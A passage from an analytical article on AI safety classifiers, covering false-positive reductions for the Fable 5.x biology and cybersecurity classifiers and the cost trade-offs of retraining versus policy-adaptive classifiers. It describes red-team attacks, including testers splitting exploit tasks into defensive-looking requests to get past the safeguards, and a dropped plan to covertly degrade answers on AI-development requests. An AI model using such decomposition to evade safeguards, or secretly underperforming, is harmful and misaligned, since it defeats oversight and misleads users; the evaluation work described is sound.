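In the better case, false positives fall by 94% and the classifier still catches every request it correctly flagged before. In the worse case, false positives fall by 88%, but 60 requests that should have been blocked now reach the stronger model. If Anthropic still wanted to block more than 150 of the original 1,000 requests, the new classifier must be missing some of them.

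Anthropic's post gives no miss rate for either version of the classifier. The word "generally" suggests that the company knows of some misses, but a reader can't tell how common they are or whether the old classifier missed as many.

Anthropic's post also says that the classifier got better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary moving to let more benign requests through. A higher threshold alone could have moved the boundary, but the classifier would then have missed more of the requests it should flag. Without a miss rate, nobody outside the company can judge how much of the 85% came from better discrimination.

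The fallback model for flagged biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. A better fallback makes each false positive less annoying without any change to the classifier.

### Fable 5.1 and the 60% figure

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as crediting a 60% reduction in false positives "in part" to a new permission to discover software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) describes the reduction more narrowly, saying that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives.

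So some of the reduction came from changing the definition of what the classifiers should block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models, Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but the classifiers still block it from searching compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software and attackers often don't, so Anthropic regards searching binaries as more commonly an offensive technique.

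For source code, this seems to replace the earlier test of whether other models could find the same flaw. If so, it is a big practical improvement, whatever one thinks of the policy. Annotators and classifiers can usually determine whether a request contains source code or a binary, so the new labels should be more consistent and stay valid longer.

The system card doesn't report how much of the 60% came from the new rule and how much from better classification, but it does report separate tests on content the rule affects and content it doesn't.

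| Content | Status before and after | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | Partly blocked before, now permitted | Fewer blocks than Fable 5 |
| Purely defensive work, such as secure coding and responding to incidents | Permitted throughout | Significantly fewer blocks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 |
| Harmful requests in the prohibited and high-risk categories | Unwanted throughout | The classifiers flagged essentially all the test examples |

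The second row matters most because defensive coding was already benign under the July categories, so the reduction there can't come from relabelling blocked requests as permitted. Anthropic still credits its revised policy with helping, plausibly because secure coding often involves looking for flaws. While much of that search was forbidden, ordinary coding was very similar to forbidden content, and permitting the search moved the boundary further from ordinary coding.

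For this test, Anthropic sampled real traffic to Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. If that model tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, the test won't detect them.

The starting point for the 60% is also unclear. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch", while ITPro reports a reduction from "before", which could refer to the June classifier that flagged more routine coding. If there were 100 false positives at launch and the June classifier raised them to 150, a 60% cut from 150 would leave 60, only 40% below the launch level.

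Biology users got no further relief in September, because Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had on Fable 5.

### Attacks on the new classifiers

Anthropic tested whether the gain came with weaker protection by running an automated attacker against both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacker, a language model without safety training, could call the guarded model up to 400 times per task. It could tell when the safeguards had blocked a request, and could go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The tasks included building ransomware and stealing data, and a program checked whether each attack worked.

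Fable 5.1 was about as robust to attacks as Fable 5. This is the best published evidence that false positives fell without a matching rise in successful attacks. Anthropic ran both models on the same set of tasks, which it had revised since its earlier reports. The tasks involve conduct that the classifiers should block under both the old and new policies, so the change of definition doesn't distort the comparison.

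The policy change affects how to read the external tests. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Fable 5.1 with its own automated attacker on 24 code files with known vulnerabilities. The attacker got the model to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but it produced no working exploits. Anthropic counts none of this as a failure, because its current policy permits it. In June, similar behaviour had contributed to the model's suspension and prompted a new classifier. Fewer reported bypasses after a policy change may therefore mean only that testers are counting fewer things as bypasses.

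Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It reported 11 possible breaks. One turned out to be permitted work because the model had found and patched a vulnerability. In the other 10, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, and in each of the four a weaker model supplied critical steps.

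More training examples wouldn't obviously stop this kind of attack. The classifier judged each piece correctly under its definition, and a definition broad enough to cover the pieces would also cover a lot of ordinary programming. The developers need a system that looks at several requests together. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 monitor usage across multiple requests for patterns of misuse.

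### Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing across three of Anthropic's products, it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. Help Net Security reports these reductions but doesn't say whether they came from a new definition, new training data or a different threshold.

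If all the blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, the three percentages imply that about three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 concerned cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). The August and November reductions together would leave about 9% of the original biology blocks (0.15 × 0.60), if people kept asking the same kinds of questions and Anthropic counted blocks the same way.

Combining the September and November figures for cybersecurity like this would be wrong, because one is a reduction in false positives and the other is a reduction in all blocks, including justified ones.

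The number of blocked requests can also fall because the mix of users has changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the company had recently expanded the programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. A laboratory that switches to Mythos no longer triggers Fable's biology classifier, even if the classifier hasn't changed. It isn't clear whether this affected the early tests.

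### Objections and Anthropic's replies

The first public dispute was over a safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5's answers worse when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and others worried that it would interfere with benchmarking and public-interest research. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic dropped the plan late on the day after the launch and said it would openly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

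In its apology, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it to find its limits. Anthropic had been able to aim the hidden safeguard narrowly, with very few false positives, and warned that the visible one would produce more of them until the classifiers improved. It also promised to make the biology and cybersecurity classifiers flag fewer harmless requests.

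Biologists had the strongest complaint about false positives. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post from the suspension period, an anonymous biologist warns that if every model had Fable 5's launch safeguards, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and a past interest in biology might be enough to trigger refusals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task. After the August update, one observer joked that the model still refused basic questions about human reproduction.

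The August update addressed much of the complaint about health and coursework, but not the biologist's deeper objection that all technology is dual-use and that Anthropic hasn't shown AI to be unusually dangerous. The biologist also argues that biology advances through slow experiments, so extra reasoning speeds it up much less than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic bases its case for the restrictions on its own assessments, which found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also says that legitimate and dangerous work can look alike. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. These examples show why the two kinds of work are hard to separate, but not how much harm an unrestricted model would cause. A lower false positive rate won't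 resolve this dispute over what the definition should forbid.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports mixed reactions at launch, with some experts warning that the guardrails might not be sufficient. Security specialists also objected because defenders lost the model's help with work they do every day. Anthropic has responded by offering defenders results instead of direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that a user who can receive only a patch or a security alert is much less able to steer the model towards harm. This helps a company that wants its own code fixed, but it is less useful to a penetration tester.

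### Comparing the changes

The June retraining shows that developers can close a specific, reported gap quickly, in this case within 18 days. It also had the usual side effect of making the classifier flag more harmless requests that resembled the attack. By contrast, harmless requests got through far more often after Anthropic revised its rules in August and September. Some of the September improvement was on defensive coding that the rules already permitted, so a better definition may help even with content that it doesn't reclassify.

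The sequence of changes doesn't show that rewriting the definition is the stronger remedy. Anthropic was trying to reduce misses in June and false positives later, so the changes were bound to have opposite effects. The biology classifier also started out blocking nearly everything. A developer whose definition is already narrow can expect far less than an 85% reduction from rewriting it.

Each change also altered more than one thing. The biology constitution took effect through new training data, and the June classifier may have had new rules as well as new examples. In September the guarded model changed too. The cybersecurity system's probe depends on the guarded model's internal activations, so Anthropic almost certainly had to refit it for Fable 5.1. Refitting alone may explain some of the differences between the two classifiers.

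Anthropic could isolate the effect of the biology constitution by training two classifiers with the same method on datasets of equal size, one generated from the old constitution and one from the new. It could then set both classifiers to miss the same share of dual-use requests and compare how many harmless requests each flagged.

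## What does each change cost, and when does each fit?

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology constitution, then had to generate new training data and retrain the classifier before users saw any difference. A policy-adaptive classifier would not have needed new data or retraining, but Anthropic would have had to pay for it to process the rules with every request. Developers usually face this same choice between a large one-time cost and a small cost for every item.

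### The three changes compared

| | New data, same definition | New definition, retrained classifier | New definition, read with each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Checking labels near the error | Writing rules and settling disputed cases | Writing rules, settling disputed cases and trying out wordings |
| Labelling | New examples of the problem | New examples, plus old ones that the edit affects | Gold set only |
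| Training | At least one run | At least one run | None |
| Extra cost per item | None | None | Reading the definition, plus any reasoning |
| Extra delay per item | None | None | Milliseconds to many seconds |
| Time to take effect | Days to weeks | Usually weeks | Minutes, once tested |
| Retesting | Existing gold set | Relabelled gold set | Relabelled gold set, including other rules in the same prompt |
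| Explaining a verdict | Hard | The rule is clear, but the classifier may not follow it | The classifier can name the rule it applied |
| Undoing the change | Restore the old version of the classifier | Restore the old version of the classifier | Restore the old text |

The times in the table are rough. Anthropic's June retraining, which was urgent, took 18 days.

A policy-adaptive classifier saves only some expert time, because someone still has to decide what the rule should be. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model label most of their data, but they still describe writing clear policies and checking the results as "quite time consuming".

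Changing the written definition instead of the training data saves mostly on labelling. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that TikTok's human annotation costs tens of millions of dollars a month. An annotator takes between 35 and 80 seconds per video. At one minute each, 10,000 labels would take about 167 hours, or twice that if two people label every item. TikTok often changes its guidelines monthly, and each time it has to retrain its annotators before they can produce new labels. A chatbot's developers need far fewer labels, but they face the same delay.

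Computing power for training is rarely the main expense when the classifier is small. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data and found that adding more didn't help. Policy-adaptive classifiers can take much more training. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with 3 billion parameters trained on 54.1 million examples. But a developer who downloads a policy-adaptive classifier doesn't pay for its training.

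Experimenting also takes much less work when the classifier reads the definition directly. OpenAI's user guide suggests running a revised policy on existing content to find rules that are too broad, and comparing alternative definitions in production. A team could try five wordings in an afternoon, whereas testing them with a classifier that learns from examples would require five sets of labels and five training runs.

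Lu and colleagues propose a way to change the rules without retraining or editing a prompt. Their system keeps a library of labelled cases, finds the ones most similar to a new item, and decides the verdict by a vote of their labels. Changing the policy this way avoids training costs, but experts still have to find and relabel the affected cases. In its best category on the Xiaohongshu posts, the system had a precision of 86.8% and a recall of 90.1%.

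### OpenAI's account of the trade-off

OpenAI has built both kinds of classifier. The newer kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, reasons from a written policy, but OpenAI reports in its launch post that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It suggests that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. In the user guide, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on only thousands of examples will probably do better. It doesn't publish the comparisons behind either statement, so developers can't tell how many labels they would need.

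Chen and colleagues compared a classifier trained on 1 million to 5 million human labels with models given TikTok's guidelines. Their results, shown as F1 scores in the table, offer a partial check.

| Labeller | Sexually suggestive content | Poor-quality content | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 62.2 | 93.4 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5, reading the guidelines | 56.5 | 80.5 | 60.5 |
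| TikTok's own model, reading the guidelines with examples and tools | 76.5 | 86.1 | 71.5 |
| Trained classifier first, TikTok's guideline reader for uncertain cases | 81.3 | 95.8 | 74.6 |

The trained classifier beat GPT-5 in all three categories, which supports OpenAI's claim. TikTok's own guideline reader beat the trained classifier on sexually suggestive content and clickbait, but its advantage may have come partly from earlier extra training on those two categories. The trained classifier did better in the third. Using both gave the best results in all three categories.

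OpenAI also warns that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI says it often starts a new model with stricter policies and relatively heavy use of its internal Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. It can update these policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

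OpenAI puts small classifiers in front of its reasoning model, which limits how much content that model has to process. The classifiers need high recall, because the reasoning model can't catch anything they don't pass on. If they forward 98% of unwanted items and the reasoning model catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93% of all unwanted items.

This arrangement can also delay when a new definition takes effect. If the developers add a rule about a subject that the small classifier doesn't flag, the reasoning model never receives the relevant items. The rule then has no effect until they retrain the small classifier or send the reasoning model a broader range of content, even though the reasoning model itself needs no training.

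OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when the harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for smaller classifiers, there are too few examples to train on, or good labels with explanations matter more than speed. Recommending it for nuanced subjects seems to conflict with the advice to train a dedicated classifier for complex risks. The choice probably depends on whether the developers have enough well-labeled examples. Without them, a reasoning model is likely to handle a difficult subject better than a small classifier.

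### Running costs and two-stage designs

Sharma and colleagues trained chemical-weapons classifiers that added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the guarded model. They chose fine-tuned classifiers over prompted ones partly because a model specialised for classification can need much less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues later greatly reduced this cost. They compared four systems, setting the cost of separate input and output classifiers at 100.

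| System | Relative cost | Traffic that reaches a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | No second stage |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | No second stage |
| Two stages, starting with a small language model | 27.8 | About 10% |
| Production system, starting with a probe | 3.5 | About 5.5% |

The second system costs more than the first because it uses a larger model to check the answers. In a two-stage system, the average cost per item is:

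cost = c₁ + q · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one item, and q is the share of items that reach the second stage. In the third system, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second, and q is 10%. The average cost per item is therefore 0.33 · c₂ + 0.10 · c₂, or about 0.43 · c₂. The first stage accounts for over three quarters of that cost, despite using the cheaper model, because it runs on every item.

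The probe avoids nearly all of that computation by reusing numbers the guarded model has already computed. For one publicly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With c₁ close to zero and q at 5.5%, the average computation falls to about 0.055 · c₂, an eighth of what it was, which agrees with the reduction they report.

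The paper's headline compute saving of about 40 times is for the production system relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the saving is about 29 times. Some of the saving comes from replacing the exchange classifier with a newer, better-optimised one, which cut compute by a factor of three, rather than from the two-stage design. If the older pair added the same 23.7% to compute that Sharma and colleagues measured, the production system would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate because the guarded models were different.

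Two-stage designs also reduce the computation that policy-adaptive classifiers need, and developers can reduce it further by limiting how much the classifier writes. Shieldstral treats the definition as a yes-or-no question and answers without written reasoning. Chakrabarti and colleagues' classifier, CoPE, answers with a single digit in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with a mode in which it predicts which policies are hard to apply to an item and writes out its reasoning only for those.

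Adding material to the prompt can mean more model calls for each post. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models 10 labelled examples for each of nine unwanted categories and for safe content. That was too much for the open-weight models to process at once, so the researchers split the categories into three groups and made three calls per post.

Tools can slow a classifier down even more. TikTok's guideline reader can look up examples, read longer explanations of a rule, and zoom in on part of a video. It takes 10 to 30 seconds per video, compared with under two seconds for the trained classifier. Labelling 200,000 videos a day takes 83.5 hours of GPU time instead of 11.1. TikTok can accept this because it labels videos offline, but a chatbot's users would probably not wait 30 seconds before each answer.

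Cost also depends on the choice of model. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well models apply policies they are given, found that GPT-5.5 had the best overall score but cost much more than several models with similar scores. Gemini-3.5-Flash was the cheapest of the leading models and scored only slightly below some of the more expensive ones.

### When does retraining pay for itself?

The prices in this example are invented. Suppose relabelling data and retraining a classifier costs $20,000 each time the definition changes. A policy-adaptive classifier avoids this cost, but for each item it has to process an extra 600 tokens of definition and generate 300 tokens of reasoning. At $0.50 per million tokens, those 900 tokens add $0.00045 per item.

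Retraining becomes cheaper once the number of items exceeds:

N = 20,000 / 0.00045 ≈ 44 million

So retraining saves money if the definition stays the same for more than about 44 million items. A service with a million items a day would reach that number in 44 days, while one with 10,000 items a day would take about 12 years. If the definition changed every month, as TikTok's guidelines often do, retraining would save money only for a service with more than about 1.5 million items a day.

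The result depends heavily on what else the developers count. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Changed assumption | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 44 million items |
| Only 5.5% of items get past a cheap first stage | 808 million items |
| Errors during the wait for retraining cost another $14,000 | 76 million items |
| The policy-adaptive classifier makes one more error per 1,000 items, at $1 each | 14 million items |

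The second row shows why a developer who already has a cheap first stage may not need to retrain. The third row assumes that retraining takes 14 days, during which the old definition causes 1,000 wrongful flags a day, each costing $1.

In the last row, the extra errors cost more than twice as much as the extra tokens, so developers should compare the two classifiers' accuracy on their own traffic before spending much time on token prices. For a category such as chemical weapons, a dollar per miss isn't a sensible price, and developers should first rule out any classifier that misses too much.

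The calculation leaves out the cost of writing the definition and relabelling the gold set, since developers have to do both either way.

### Using a large model to label data for a small one

Developers can combine the flexibility of a written definition with the low running cost of a small trained classifier. They write the definition, give it to a larger policy-adaptive model to label a large sample of content, and train the small classifier on those labels. The larger model runs only when they need new labels. When the definition changes, they use it to relabel the sample and then retrain the small classifier.

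At the invented price above, having a model read the definition and reason about each of 100,000 items would cost $45, plus the cost of processing the items. People labeling one item a minute would need nearly 1,700 hours. If cheaper labels cut the total cost of retraining from $20,000 to $6,000, retraining would pay for itself after about 13 million items instead of 44 million.

Chen and colleagues report savings from labelling videos with a model at TikTok, but they give costs only relative to human labelling. Running the model on TikTok's own computers costs 6.8% as much per video as having a person label it, and they estimate that a commercial model would cost 34% to 51% as much. TikTok accepts the model's label when the model is confident and sends the other videos to people, which reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate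 promotions.

A small classifier trained this way can outperform the models that labelled its data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes work by Horych and colleagues in which several language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained only on these labels did about as well as classifiers trained on human labels. They also scored 5–9% higher than the language models on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that takes account of true and false positives and negatives. This is plausible because voting and training both average out random mistakes, though neither would remove a mistake that all the models share.

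Chakrabarti and colleagues used a similar method to train CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model. They had a language model reword each policy, then used a labelling tool powered by GPT-4 to apply both versions to the same content. Where the labels differed, people reviewed the item and corrected the label, and the team used what it learned to clarify the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed closely (F1 above 0.9). With this method, people didn't have to label most of the content, or relabel all of it whenever the policy changed significantly.

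CoPE's F1 on hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, which the researchers estimate is about 100 times larger. On harassment, the figures were 73% and 30%. But many of the test labels came from the same process as CoPE's training labels, so CoPE could have learned patterns specific to the labelling tool. On Ethos, an outside dataset of hate speech, the two models tied at 84%, which is still a very good result for such a small model. CoPE also reads the definition with each item, so developers who train a smaller model can still change what it flags by editing the definition.

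Results from more specialised classifiers support the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a larger classifier, and it did about as well as one trained on the original labels. *BARRED* generates training data from only a task description and a small set of unlabelled examples, and its experiments showed that checking the generated labels was critical. *Fence* (2026) proposes having language models generate deliberately difficult examples so that developers can update small guardrails without collecting new data.

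The small classifier can be very cheap to run. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 to label text from 24 public datasets, then trains classifiers small enough to run on an ordinary processor. It also separates datasets whose licenses allow commercial use from those whose licenses don't, a distinction developers could easily overlook when gathering training data.

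The main danger is that the small classifier will learn the large model's systematic errors. When Chen and colleagues grouped videos by language, their guideline reader wrongly flagged 13.2% of permitted videos in the group where it performed worst, compared with 8.6% elsewhere. A classifier trained on those labels would probably flag too many videos in that language too. Adding a second model to review the labels may not help, because in their study it often gave the same label as the first.

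Policy-adaptive models also tend to keep flagging content that a new definition permits, as the tests described earlier found. If developers added an exception for household safety and then had one of these models label the training data, it might still mark the student's question about bleach and ammonia as unwanted. The small classifier would then learn the old rule from the new labels. Experts should therefore check the labels on examples related to the edited clause, even if they accept most of the others without review.

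### Which change fits which situation?

| Situation | What to try first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A new disguise for a known harm | New training data | The definition already covers the harm |
| A line in the wrong place | A new definition, with retraining if the classifier learned the old one from examples | More data under the old definition would reinforce the mistake |
| A new kind of harm with no examples | A policy-adaptive classifier, then a trained one | A written rule can take effect before anyone has collected examples |
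| Different rules for different customers | A definition read with each item | One model can serve every customer |
| An urgent fix | A temporary rule or threshold change, followed by a proper repair | Retraining takes too long |
| Scores in the right order, but too many or too few flags | A new threshold | The classifier already separates the two classes |
| Requests that are legitimate only from certain people | Verified access for trusted users | The text doesn't show who is asking |

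For a new kind of harm, the policy-adaptive classifier can help collect the examples needed to train its replacement. Experts review what it flags and a sample of what it passes, and the reviewed examples become the first labelled data. Once the developers have a few thousand good examples and the definition has stopped changing, they can test whether a classifier trained on those examples does better.

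Training a separate classifier for each set of rules quickly becomes impractical, since a company with 200 customers might have to maintain 200 classifiers. *OpenGuardrails* offers a simpler option, in which each request specifies which categories to check and how sensitive to be. A bank could check for leaks of private data, while a fiction-writing service could turn off the political category. This is enough if customers only want to choose different categories from the same list, but adding a new category still requires a classifier that can take a written definition as input.

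Temporary rules can be quick to add and to check. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that writes a new rule about two seconds after it detects a successful attack. The rule blocks requests that match a text pattern or are similar in meaning to the attack. Checking requests against the rules adds 11 to 15 milliseconds. A language model then takes about a second to check the answer to each request the rules let through.

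In one test with 520 prompts, the system wrote about 240 rules for $2–3, or roughly one cent each. But checking a request against the list of text patterns takes longer as the list grows, and a hastily written rule can easily block harmless requests. Developers should give each temporary rule an expiry date and use the attacks it catches as training examples.

Changing the threshold is just as quick and needs no new rule, but a threshold high enough to let the student's question through would also let through any harmful request with a similar score. It is acceptable as a permanent fix only if testing finds a threshold that keeps the rates of wrongly flagged harmless requests and missed harmful ones tolerable.

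Verified access is slower to set up because the company has to check who people are and what work they do. It also has to watch for stolen accounts. It makes sense for penetration testers and some biologists, whose requests can be identical to an attacker's. It would be unreasonable to require it of the student, who is only asking about household safety.

If the definition is too broad and retraining will take weeks, developers can also use a policy-adaptive classifier to review only what the old classifier flags. At a flag rate of 0.05%, reading the new definition for every flag in a million exchanges would cost about 23 cents at the invented price. The old classifier would still flag the student's question, but the second one could apply the household safety exception and release the question. This works only for narrowing a definition, because the second classifier never receives what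 the first one passed. The developers would also need to test the second classifier on harmful requests, since any it wrongly released would be new misses.
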